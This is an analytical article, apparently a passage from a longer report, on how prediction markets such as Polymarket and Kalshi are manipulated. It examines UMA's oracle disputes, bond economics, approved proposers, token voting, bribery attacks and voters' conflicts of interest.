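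| Market's confidence in the favourite | Underdog wins after a push in its favour, single price | Normal periods, single price | Underdog wins after a push in its favour, 60-second average | Normal periods, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
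| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The single-price figures cover May 20 to August 6, and the averages cover August 14 to October 31. The study measures confidence 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one.

Deliberate manipulation fits the evidence much better than innocent hedging does, although the study cannot show what any particular trader intended. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts can buy bitcoin to offset the risk, and would also have reason to trade differently after the rule change. But market makers' exposure built up gradually during the five minutes, while the bitcoin orders arrived in a burst at the end. There is also almost nothing left to hedge when one side is more than 90% likely to win.

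Dai and colleagues also recommend longer contracts. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same price feed and was heavily traded, but its launch raised the late imbalance by only 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In their model, a push matters only if earlier buy and sell orders have roughly cancelled out, which becomes rarer as the number of informed traders grows. If one order in five comes from someone who knows which way the price should go, the model gives a 48% chance that a push could decide the result after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred.

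### What the defences cost

Using several independent sources would probably have defeated the Paris spike, since no nearby station recorded it. Suppose three stations show highs of 18.5°C, 18.8°C and 19.0°C, and someone heats the second sensor to 21.9°C. The median only rises from 18.8°C to 19.0°C, though that could still change the payout if a boundary lies between the two figures. The main drawback is that honest sources also disagree, especially about the position of a front line, so the rule must specify how many have to agree and what happens if they don't.

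Sources can also look more independent than they are. The bitcoin contract already used a feed that combines prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price gaps keep those prices close together, so manipulating the price on Binance could also move it on the others. News outlets can also share a source. An Indian business site had already quoted Fabian's report, so a rule that counted outlets could have counted the same reporter twice.

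Averaging over time worked well for bitcoin, and Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute. But the contract no longer pays on the price at a particular moment, so it is a slightly different product for someone who wants protection against that exact price, and real news in the last few seconds has little effect. Longer contracts also make traders wait longer for the result. Averaging doesn't help with a one-off event, such as a missile strike.

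A delay for corrections would have stopped the Myrnohrad payout, because the false edit was gone by morning. ISW now adds a note to its map when the day's changes are final, and a market could wait for that note. But a delay ties up traders' money and gives people more time to pressure a source. A platform that waits should suspend trading, so that nobody can build a position during the delay and then pressure the reporter, although this would also prevent existing holders from selling.

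Position limits reduce the reward for tampering, but only if they cap the number of contracts rather than the stake. The Paris trader risked $119, so a $1,000 limit on stakes would have changed nothing. A limit of 1,000 contracts would have cut the profit from $21,398 to about $1,000. The same limit would also restrict honest traders with good information, which makes prices less accurate. It would be hard to enforce on a blockchain, where one person can use many wallets, unless the exchange checks identities. It also would not protect against someone like Armstrong, who may have no position.

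Under Core Principle 3 of the US Commodity Exchange Act, a regulated exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange can certify this itself, with an analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In March 2026, CFTC staff singled out contracts that depend on one person or a small group, the legal news site Mondaq reported. The CFTC also asked the public how it should judge whether a contract is too easy to manipulate (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026).

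In June, the CFTC proposed replacing its blanket bans on five kinds of event contract with case-by-case public interest reviews. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) says the proposal favours aggregate sports results, such as a final score, over bets on one person's actions.

A strict version of this test would have excluded the Coinbase contract, but it could also exclude questions worth forecasting, such as whether a president will sign a bill. A looser version depends on the judgement of exchanges, which earn money from the contracts they certify. Kalshi was already subject to Core Principle 3 when it listed the Coinbase contract. The Paris bets were on Polymarket's international exchange, which the CFTC does not regulate.

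## Taking a first answer and letting others challenge it

A vote by UMA's token holders takes days, and most Polymarket questions have obvious answers, so the optimistic oracle uses a vote only when someone challenges a proposed answer. This means somebody has to notice the wrong answers, and people with money at stake can slow the process by challenging correct ones.

### Two rounds before a vote

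Suppose a proposer posts the usual $750 bond at noon and names "yes" as the outcome. If nobody objects by 2 p.m., the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward. If someone disputes the answer at 1 p.m. by posting a matching $750, the market abandons that request and a second one opens under the same rules, with a new proposal and challenge window. The market waits for a vote only if there is a second dispute.

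UMA says the restart keeps a single mistake by a proposer or disputer from delaying the payout. The restart itself usually adds little delay. In Nechepurenko's blockchain records, the median wait between a restart and the next proposal was 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the contract version. After a second dispute, the median wait for settlement was roughly three to four days. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours of debate on UMA's Discord server, followed by about 48 hours of voting.

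The first dispute still has to be decided, because two people have posted bonds on it. According to OpenZeppelin's audit, UMA's voters also rule on the abandoned request, but their ruling affects only the bonds. If a second "yes" goes unchallenged and the voters later reject the first "yes", the market still pays "yes".

Voters can also answer "too early". Suppose a market is about whether a minister will resign by December 31, and someone proposes "no" on December 20. Nobody can know the outcome yet, so the proposer loses the bond even if "no" turns out to be right. When voters give this answer on a second or later request, the market stays open and a new request replaces the old one.

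Disputes most often end as "too early". Liu and colleagues found this result in 1,792 of 3,323 UMA votes, or 54%. Waiting would have prevented these disputes.

### What a challenger stands to gain

Let *B* be the bond, *s* the share of the loser's bond that goes to the winner, and *p* the chance that a challenge succeeds. A challenger with no position in the market gains *sB* by winning and loses *B* by losing. Disputing pays on average only if

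*p* > 1 / (1 + *s*)

If the winner collects half of the loser's bond, a challenger risks $750 to gain $375 and needs a better than 2/3 chance of being right to expect a profit. If fees cut the gain to a third of the bond, that threshold rises to 3/4. The threshold doesn't depend on the bond's size, so a larger bond raises the reward for finding an error without changing how sure a challenger has to be.

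A trader with a position has more to gain. If a successful challenge is worth another *V* dollars on that position, the trader needs only

*p* > *B* / (*V* + (1 + *s*)*B*)

With $10,000 riding on the result and half the loser's bond going to the winner, that is 750 / 11,125, or about 7%.

The restart complicates this calculation because the bond and the trader's position now depend on different rulings. A trader who is certain to lose the first $750 bond might still dispute, since they would break even if a second round raised the chance of a $10,000 payout by 7.5 percentage points. But if the next proposer gives the same answer, the trader must post another $750 to get a vote that affects the position. The last two rows below assume that voters rule the same way on both requests.

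| Challenger | Money posted | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| No position, one dispute | $750 | 67% |
| $10,000 at stake, one dispute | $750 | 7% |
| $10,000 at stake, disputes both rounds | $1,500 | 12% |
| $1 million at stake, disputes both rounds | $1,500 | 0.15% |

A standard bond therefore hardly deters a large trader, though it is a serious deterrent to an outsider with a hunch. In a market the size of the Iran contract, someone will almost always find it worthwhile to dispute an answer that leaves any room for argument. The bond also does little to stop large traders from proposing false answers. A trader who holds 10,000 contracts on the losing side and proposes the wrong answer risks $750 to gain $10,000, which is profitable on average if there is more than about a 7% chance that nobody will notice.

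Bonds could be larger in markets with more money at stake. UMA's newer contract lets a manager change the bond on a single request before anyone proposes an answer. With a $7,500 bond, the trader with $10,000 at stake would need a 35% chance of success to justify one dispute. But an honest challenger would also have to put up $7,500 and leave it there until the voters ruled.

Getting the money back also depends on a trusted operator. OpenZeppelin points out that only an approved "resolver" can release the bonds from an abandoned request, so an honest challenger has to wait for a resolver to close a case that no longer affects the market. The auditors suggested letting anyone release the bonds after a grace period, but UMA's team declined because it considers the resolver's control part of the design.

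### The move to approved proposers

Until September 2025, anyone could propose an answer to a Polymarket question. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explained that many of the wrong answers came from newcomers who did not understand the process. Other people encouraged some of them to propose, then disputed their proposals for profit. This trick is easy with a premature proposal, because the challenger doesn't need to know how the event will end.

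Even frequent proposers could lose large sums. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* reports that two of them, Wizard and Lonfus, lost a combined $32,250 in disputes, equal to 43 standard bonds.

On August 6, 2025, UMA's token holders approved a new oracle contract that can restrict who proposes answers but still lets anyone dispute them. The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. To qualify, an address needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95%, though The Block reported that the list also included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA.

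UMA's figures gave good reason for the change. Over those three months, the listed addresses had made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, while everyone else was right 85.8% of the time. The other 4% of proposals therefore contained about two-thirds of the errors, so excluding those proposers should have cut errors by roughly that much. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell 59% and total disputes fell 68% in the first month after enforcement began on September 5. The fall in errors is close to the expected two-thirds, though the comparison covers only one month before and one month after.

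The accuracy gap also explains why newcomers lost money. If a correct proposal earned an illustrative reward of $5 and someone caught every error, a proposer with 99.7% accuracy would earn about $2.70 per proposal on average, while one with 85.8% accuracy would lose about $102.

UMA soon relaxed the entry test so that more people could respond quickly, and the list grew to 177 addresses by November 2025. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address now needs five proposals in six months, with accuracy still above 95%, so someone with only five proposals must have got them all right. This is a weak test, because a proposer who is right 85.8% of the time has a 47% chance of getting five in a row right. The same proposer would have about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, which the original rule required of someone with exactly 20 proposals. Monthly reviews should remove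 some of the people who got in by luck.

Newcomers have to build their record on requests open to everyone, but PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* reports that most Polymarket markets accept proposals only from listed addresses. Proposals on Predict.fun, another prediction market, now count toward that record too.

Critics objected that the list excluded skilled people and abandoned the principle of an open oracle. According to PolymarketGuide, they also complained that most of the listed addresses belonged to bots or to Risk Labs and Polymarket staff. One alternative was to remove the "Propose Resolution" button from Polymarket's site, since many inexperienced users first encountered the oracle there. This would have kept out casual proposers without banning anyone, but people could still have sent newcomers directly to the oracle.

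Other critics wanted Polymarket to write clearer rules instead. Clearer rules would help define words such as "suit" and "permanent", which a list of careful proposers does not do. But they would not have prevented most of the "too early" cases, where proposers ignored a date or acted before the result was known. The two remedies address different disputes, which may be why the number of disputed markets rose again in 2026 despite the list.

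Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* presents the list of approved proposers as a response to the false ruling on the Ukraine mineral deal. Approved proposers might have avoided the premature "yes" in that market, but the list does not restrict who votes, and the voters made the final ruling.

### How often people object

Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes on Polymarket through November 2025, or about one dispute per 100 proposals. The rate varied widely between versions of the contract that connects Polymarket to UMA. In the table, "NegRisk" is a version for events with several rival outcomes, such as an election with many candidates.

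| Contract version | Proposals | Disputes | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,006 | 22 | 0.7% |
| V2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| V3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| NegRisk | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |
| V4 | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |

V4 supports a list of approved proposers, but the table doesn't establish that the list caused the drop from 2.6% to 0.3%. V3.1 had no such list, and its rate was already below 1%. The versions also ran at different times and probably handled different mixes of questions, and Nechepurenko could not establish which V4 requests enforced the list. UMA's before-and-after figures are better evidence, though they cover only two months.

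A Polymarket spokeswoman quoted by Yellow gave a much lower figure, saying that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger UMA votes. The restart explains most of the difference. Of the 1,604 disputes, 253 concerned a restarted request, where the vote decides the payout. Another 22 came from the original contracts, which had no restart. Together, these 275 disputes make up 0.17% of proposals, which rounds to Polymarket's figure.

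So 0.2% is a fair estimate of how often voters decide a market, but they vote more often than that because they also rule on first-round disputes to allocate the bonds. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues counted 3,323 votes, although their data may also cover a longer period.

The percentage also depends on which markets are counted. Yellow cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that implies at least 1,500 disputes in a year. If those were 0.2% of contracts, Polymarket would have had about 750,000 contracts. That is conceivable, because a single series of five-minute bitcoin contracts adds 288 a day, but those settle from a price feed and can never reach UMA. Including them would lower the dispute rate without making disputes any less likely in other markets. Counting contracts also gives a $345 million market the same weight as a $500 one.

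A few addresses make most of the proposals. In September 2025, the busiest address made 66% of proposals on V4 and the top five made 85%. By November, as the list grew, those shares had fallen to 45% and 71%, with 89 addresses active. Disputes were more spread out, with 39 addresses filing the 64 disputes on V4 that month and the busiest filing eight. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration could be higher. If the busiest proposer's software misread a source, the same mistake could appear in many markets at once, and challengers would have two hours to find it.

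### A wrong answer that nobody challenged

A low dispute rate can mean that the answers are right or that nobody is checking them. Nechepurenko found that from September to November 2025, between 99.8% and 99.9% of first proposals on V4 matched the final settlement. But a wrong answer that nobody disputes becomes the final settlement, so it counts as a match. UMA's accuracy figures probably have the same problem, since they cover proposals that settled.

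This kind of failure happened in a market on a baseball game between the Houston Astros and the Los Angeles Dodgers. Someone proposed the wrong answer, and it became final because nobody challenged it in time, even though the question needed no interpretation and anyone could have looked up the score.

PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* attributes the problem to how users learn about proposals. Polymarket's Discord server had an alert for each proposal, but no direct link to the page for disputing it. UMA's Discord server and oracle site had the details, but mostly experienced users followed them. On Polymarket's site, the market was marked "In Review", but the proposed answer and the dispute button were in the rules section, where few people looked. A trader who had backed the right team could easily have assumed the payout was coming.

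Even a trader who noticed would have had to find $750 within two hours to object, which is a lot of money to protect a $40 bet. Everyone on the winning side benefits from a challenge, so each of them can wait for someone else to pay for it.

By making errors rarer, the approved list also made it less worthwhile for professional checkers to look for them. Suppose a successful challenge earns $375. If 14.2% of proposals are wrong, as among the unlisted proposers, checking one at random is worth about $53. If 0.3% are wrong, it is worth about $1.13, and only if no other challenger gets there first. UMA tells projects in its documentation to expect that "someone is always watching". At about a dollar per check, the bonds alone may not pay enough to ensure this, but UMA also recruits a volunteer verification team to help.

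### Longer reviews and Protocol V2

The length of UMA's challenge window now depends on the proposal. Risk Labs runs software that reviews each answer and flags doubtful ones. Flagged proposals get a longer window, and Risk Labs staff decide when it ends. A contentious geopolitical question can stay open well past two hours, while an unflagged sports result may settle in as little as 15 minutes.

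This allows more time for challenges where disagreement is likely, but it would help in another case like Astros v. Dodgers only if the software caught the error. If it didn't, the public would have less time to challenge the answer than before. For a plain sports score, a reliable automatic check is probably more useful than an extra hour and three-quarters when nobody is checking. But the protection then comes mainly from Risk Labs rather than from potential challengers.

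Protocol V2, a new set of contracts that Polymarket rolled out in autumn 2026, also relies on trusted operators. Polymarket had already used the name "V2" for an April 2026 upgrade of its exchange, as the blockchain data company Dune notes. The V2 in the table above is different from both.

Under Polymarket's current rules, prediction markets still resolve through UMA's optimistic oracle, and disputed answers go to UMA's voters. Polymarket's developer notes also mention a proposal window on "Polymarket's v2 oracle", separate from UMA's, which suggests the company has added its own layer for some markets.

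The main change is that UMA now controls the connection between Polymarket and its oracle. The OpenZeppelin audit describes a new UMA-owned contract that replaces the adapter through which Polymarket previously created its requests. Polymarket registers a question and its rules, then UMA's operators open the request and choose the reward, the bond and the length of the challenge window. They can also open replacement requests after a dispute or a "too early" ruling.

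In this arrangement, an unchallenged answer becomes final only after the challenge window has closed and a resolver with special permission has settled it. Polymarket's developer notes include a status for proposals that are still under review after their window has closed, and Polymarket gives no estimated settlement time for them. The extra step lets staff stop an obvious mistake that the public missed, but it also lets them delay a correct answer.

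OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity flaws in its audit, but it assumed that all these operators were honest. One problem it found was that a routine setting could block a market. If UMA had raised the minimum challenge window above the range registered for an existing question, nobody could have opened a replacement request after a dispute, and only Polymarket's own override could have resolved the market. UMA fixed this before the audit ended.

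Some of this control dates from August 2025, when UMA token holders approved *UMIP-189*, a proposal that allowed Polymarket and Risk Labs to upgrade the oracle contract if both signed. The public can still challenge an answer, but the two companies have a large say in who proposes it, how long the challenge window lasts and when an unchallenged answer becomes final.

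## Deciding a dispute by a vote of token holders

Once a Polymarket question reaches UMA's voters, the answer depends on who holds UMA's token and how they expect each other to vote. Anyone can buy the token, and most voters are anonymous. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports 354 UMA votes tied to Polymarket in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier.

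### How the vote works

UMA's *FAQs* and UMA's *DVM 2.0* describe how the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM) reaches a ruling.

1. *Staking.* Holders lock up tokens in order to vote, and each staked token carries one vote. They can stake until the sealed stage of a vote ends, so a trader can buy tokens after a dispute has begun and still vote on it. Withdrawing them takes seven days, during which they cannot vote.

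2. *Sealed vote.* For 24 hours, voters submit their answers as hashes. A hash is a scrambled code, which the voter's software computes here from the answer and a secret number. Nobody else can work out the answer from the code.

3. *Disclosure.* Over the next 24 hours, voters publish their answers and secret numbers, and the DVM checks them against the codes. Anyone who skips this step counts as absent.

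4. *Count.* The options are "yes", "no", 50-50 and "too early". An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens have voted and at least 65% of all staked tokens support it. Otherwise the question goes to another round, and after four failed rounds it becomes eligible for deletion.

5. *Rewards and penalties.* Voters who chose a losing answer, and stakers who did not vote, lose 0.1% of their stake. This is called *slashing*. The DVM divides the lost tokens among the winning voters in proportion to their stakes. All stakers also earn newly issued tokens, at a rate of about 17% a year.

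Stakers who don't vote make the 65% threshold harder to reach. If holders have staked 20 million tokens, an answer needs the votes of 13 million. If the owners of 4 million don't vote, the answer needs 81% of the votes cast. A group with just over 35% of the stake can block every answer, although PolymarketGuide notes that Polymarket can step in if the delay causes problems.

UMA's *FAQs* say that an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens, but the threshold applies only to staked tokens. Devor's figures for token price and market value imply that about 90 million tokens are in circulation. In the example above, an attacker could reach the threshold by buying 13 million tokens from existing stakers. Buying from other holders would take about 37 million, because the attacker's own stake would increase the number of staked tokens. Both figures are well below 65% of the supply.

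The penalties for a single vote are small. Suppose that, of 20 million staked tokens, 15 million are used to vote "yes", 3 million to vote "no", and 2 million are not used. The holders who voted "no" or didn't vote lose 5,000 tokens in total. A holder with 10,000 staked tokens loses 10 by voting "no" or not voting, and gains 3.3 by voting "yes". At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, these amounts are worth $5.10 and $1.70.

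UMA originally set the penalty for missing a vote so that missing every vote would roughly cancel out a staker's rewards. But in March 2026 there were 354 votes, and a staker who missed them all would have lost about 30% of their stake. Avoiding every penalty meant voting on more than eleven disputes a day, which gave voters a strong reason to rely on someone else's judgement.

Some token holders vote through UMA.rocks, a pool that votes with its members' tokens. According to Polymarket Guide's *Exclusive Interview* with the pool's founder, one team originally decided the pool's vote on every dispute. After "Suitgate", the pool handed these decisions to a committee that decides by majority vote.

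### Why voters might tell the truth

The DVM cannot check an answer against the facts, so it rewards voters for agreeing with each other. The idea that this produces honest answers comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate often match each other's choices by picking the most obvious option, called a *Schelling point*. If a voter expects the others to look up the facts and report them, the safest course is to do the same.

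The table uses the figures from the example above and assumes that the winning side is the same size in both columns.

| Voter with 10,000 tokens | Most others choose the true answer | Most others choose the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the true answer | Gains $1.70 | Loses $5.10 |
| Chooses the false answer | Loses $5.10 | Gains $1.70 |

Sealed voting is supposed to keep voters independent. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that the truth is the most likely consensus among people who do not collude, so nobody should see how others have voted until everyone has finished.

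The weakness of the argument is that the payoffs in the table are symmetrical, so the true answer pays only if voters expect most of the others to choose it. They can safely expect that for a baseball score, which everyone can look up. But when the dispute is about a word such as "permanent", voters may find it easier to agree on a note from the platform or the opinion of a large holder than on the best reading of the rule.

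Polymarket ran a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping, China's president, in March 2026. According to Devor, Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed one. On March 29, the odds of "yes" climbed to 96.5% without any new reports of a conversation, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "yes" on Discord. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "no".

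The voters could reasonably defend their decision, because UMA expects them to take clarifications into account. But if they voted as they did because of the clarification, Polymarket had effectively decided the dispute itself. The episode also shows that the sealed stage hides little, because voters can announce their choices whenever they like. One person told DL News that swaying a ruling took "momentum when it matters", and that people who posted their objections later were too late.

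UMA advises voters to use market odds only as a sanity check, and to consider extra research before voting against strong odds. But a voter who relies on the odds during a dispute may be following traders who are trying to guess how the vote will go.

For these reasons, a large majority is weak evidence that a ruling is correct. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes a Canadian trader, Garrick Wilhelm, who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed over whether it counted as a deal with Hezbollah. In UMA's vote, 87% decided that it did, Yellow reports. In the vote on the June Iran contract, the majority was over 99%. Either the losing side's reading was weaker than it seemed or the voters were good at predicting one another, and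 the tally alone can't show which.

### The "P + epsilon" attack

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described how an outsider could exploit a system that pays each voter an amount *P* for matching the majority. The attacker promises *P* plus a small extra amount, *epsilon*, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but pays only if the true answer wins.

Under UMA's rules, the bribe must also cover the penalty for losing. In the example, a voter with 10,000 tokens is $6.80 better off on the winning side than on the losing side, so suppose the attacker offers $7 per 10,000 tokens.

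| Voter with 10,000 tokens | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the true answer | Gains $1.70 | Loses $5.10 |
| Chooses the false answer | Loses $5.10, receives $7, gains $1.90 overall | Gains $1.70 |

Each voter now earns more by choosing the false answer, however the others vote. If they all choose it, it wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker needs only enough money to make the promise believable. At this rate, $14,000 would cover all 20 million tokens.

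Sealed voting doesn't rule out this kind of bribery, although UMA's defenders have argued that it does. Asianet Newsable repeats the claim that bribery "can't be verified" because nobody sees the running tally, but the DVM publishes every vote at the disclosure stage, and this attacker pays only after the result. A smart contract could hold the money and pay out according to the published votes, so the voters wouldn't have to trust the attacker.

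A better reply is that voters own the token, so they lose money if a corrupt ruling lowers its value. UMA acknowledges that its 0.1% penalties are small and says that the real security comes from this potential loss. A voter with 10,000 tokens has $5,100 at risk, which makes a $7 bribe look like a poor deal. Still, one small voter hardly affects the result, so each can take the bribe and hope that the others refuse. Concentrated ownership makes the system safer in this respect, because large holders' own votes may decide the ruling and they can't count on others to prevent the loss.

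The attack can also fail, because the false answer cannot win if the owners of more than 35% of the stake refuse the offer on principle. If the true answer eventually wins, the attacker has to pay everyone who accepted. Traders who would lose money from a false ruling could make a counter-offer. They stand to lose about as much as other traders stand to gain, but they would need to organise within a day or two.

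DL News saw chat logs in which a UMA token holder said that prominent Polymarket bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. Such a request may be improper, but it is a bribe only if the bettor offers something in return.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

The best-known accusation that someone captured a UMA vote concerns a $7 million market from March 2025 on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April* reproduces most of the market's rule. The deal could involve mining rights, future rights to resources, exchanges of rare earths for aid, or "any other form of cooperation related to rare earth elements". An announcement was enough, even if the deal took effect later or never. The resolver was to rely on official information from the two governments.

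A companion market from February had nearly identical terms. Struct's *Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal by Friday* shows that it required the two countries to "agree to any deal" that explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earths or minerals. The wording allowed a very broad range of deals and did not require a signature, but both countries still had to agree.

Ukraine and the United States had not agreed on a mineral deal when someone proposed in March that Polymarket's market on it resolve "yes". Someone else challenged the proposal, and the dispute went to UMA's voters. Polymarket clarified that "yes" was too early because there was no mutual agreement. On that view, the voters should have answered "too early", and the market would have resolved "no" if April arrived without a deal. Instead they ruled "yes". CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves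 Incorrectly* reports that the market's odds had jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25.

Users accused a large token holder of casting 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the total vote, though Yellow attributes the 25% to a single wallet. A crypto threat researcher called it a governance attack, meaning someone had used voting power in UMA to take money from the market.

Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports. But it refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure", and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. The year before, it had compensated traders after the ruling on Barron Trump.

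The large holder could not have decided the vote alone. An earlier audit by OpenZeppelin (2022) described the rules at the time, which required an answer to get more than 50% of the votes. If the holder's 5 million tokens made up a quarter of the vote, the owners of more than 5 million other tokens must also have voted "yes". Still, a block that size can influence other voters if they know about it. With those tokens behind it, "yes" needed just over a third of the remaining votes, and anyone who expected it to win had a financial reason to vote for it too.

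The accusation also depends on whether the token holder owned "yes" contracts or was acting for someone who did, which a large share of the vote does not show. The jump in the odds is consistent with an attack, because contracts bought at 9 cents would have paid more than ten times their cost. But traders may also have been reacting to signs of how the voters were leaning, as they later did in the Trump–Xi market.

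UMA says that nobody took over the vote and that established voters ruled too soon. A later change gives this some support. In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications in its voting app so that all voters would have the same information. Before then, someone who relied on the app could have missed the clarification. But no qualifying deal followed before the deadline, so "too soon" is a generous description. It is also odd that experienced voters didn't choose "too early", the most common result of UMA's votes. Carelessness and pressure to vote the same way as a large token holder could explain the ruling, though a plan to profit from it remains possible.

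At the same time, UMA raised the threshold from a simple majority to 65%. This would have prevented the mineral ruling only if "yes" had won with less than 65%. Polymarket also used a tighter rule in its next market on the subject. The April market required a deal to be "officially signed or otherwise formally adopted by both parties", according to Struct's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before May*. This left much less room to argue over whether the countries had agreed, whoever was voting.

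The case also casts doubt on UMA's main defence. The *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says UMA has always assumed that a successful attack would send the token's value to zero, but calls this "probably not entirely true". Fourteen months after the ruling, the token still traded at 51 cents and Polymarket still sent disputes to its holders. The price had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, but one ruling cannot explain a decline that long. Investors may have seen the ruling as a mistake. Even so, a widely known false result did not destroy the token, and a future attacker could take that into account.

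### A few large voters

UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024) described the voters as "reasonable strangers" without a direct stake in the outcome. Two analyses of blockchain records, published in May 2026, describe them differently.

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal examined a year of votes and found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. Voting was even more concentrated in the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, where three addresses supplied over 70% of the votes, according to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*. Nicole and Pogkas, in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, identify nine wallets with enough tokens to sway or determine rulings.

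As with proposers' addresses, one person can control several wallets, so ownership may be more concentrated than the wallets suggest. It may also be more dispersed, because a pool such as UMA.rocks votes with tokens that belong to many people. But if a committee decides how the pool votes, a small group still controls those votes.

Concentrated voting power weakens the Schelling-point argument, which assumes that voters can't coordinate. Ten people can easily talk to one another, and each can learn how the others usually vote. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, similarly criticizes predictable groups of voters. It also objects to giving each token one vote, since this lets large holders dominate.

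The 65% threshold makes a false ruling harder to obtain, but a few large wallets can still reach it together, and a smaller group can block a correct ruling. Even a delay may help a trader who is about to lose, because the market stays open and its price can recover enough for the trader to sell.

### Voters with bets on the result

The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Yellow reports that at least one voter had a financial stake in the result in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five.

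Barron's found such conflicts far more often. For Devor's article, it took a random sample of 50 Polymarket markets that UMA's voters had resolved over a recent four-month period and used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain data. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet. Two voters in the Trump–Xi dispute also held "no" contracts and voted "no".

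The gap between 72% and nearly 20% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 50. The two publications cover different periods and may use different methods to link wallets or different definitions of a financial stake. Both counts could omit people who bet from one wallet and voted from another with no visible link between them. The true share of disputes with a conflicted voter is therefore uncertain, but such conflicts are clearly common.

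A match between a vote and a bet does not prove that the bet influenced the vote. Someone who honestly thinks the answer is "yes" has reason to buy "yes" and vote for it. Because trading continues during the vote, a large holder who has already decided to vote "yes" can also buy "yes" contracts before announcing their vote. They could then profit from private information about the vote, even if "yes" were the right answer.

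Even the perfect record in the Barron's sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because voters who change their minds about the answer can sell their contracts before voting. Those who still hold bets will mostly be people who agree with them. Stronger evidence would come from comparing voters who bought contracts before the dispute arose with voters in the same disputes who had no bets. If the bettors chose the side they had bet on much more often than the others did, the money would be a likely explanation.

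UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Even if he is right, these voters may have influenced others through public statements, and such votes could matter in a close vote.

The penalty seems too small to support Polymarket's reply that slashing strongly discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. A voter with 100,000 tokens loses about $51 for being on the losing side, while 1,000 winning contracts pay $1,000. Ignoring the small reward for voting with the majority, a voter who held those contracts would gain on average if a dishonest vote raised the chance of the payout by just over five percentage points. Slashing also punishes only the losing side, so if the conflicted voters win, the DVM rewards them and penalises those who voted honestly.

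The mismatch is worse for the largest holders. At the May 2026 price, someone with 5 million tokens, the amount in the mineral deal case, would lose about $2,550 for a wrong vote. That is small compared with the sums in a multimillion-dollar market, and such a holder has a much better chance of changing the result.

### Whether to exclude conflicted voters

Osipovich and Kessler reported in May that nothing prevented token holders from voting on bets in which they had a personal stake. As of late November 2026, UMA's *FAQs* listed penalties for wrong and missed votes but no rule that voters must disclose their bets or abstain. UMA's guide for voters warns that people who comment on a dispute may be trying to influence the vote for profit. It tells voters to check claims independently but does not bar the commenters from voting.

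On its own initiative, UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation, Chepkova reports. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them and defended the practice, saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The pool's founder has said he plans to leave its voting committee eventually to avoid conflicts of his own.

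Scout has a point about knowledge, because traders with money in a market are likely to have read its rules and followed the evidence, while a voter with eleven disputes to decide that day may have done neither. But UMA could use the traders' knowledge without letting them vote. They could present evidence on Discord and disclose their positions, and people without bets on that market could decide the dispute.

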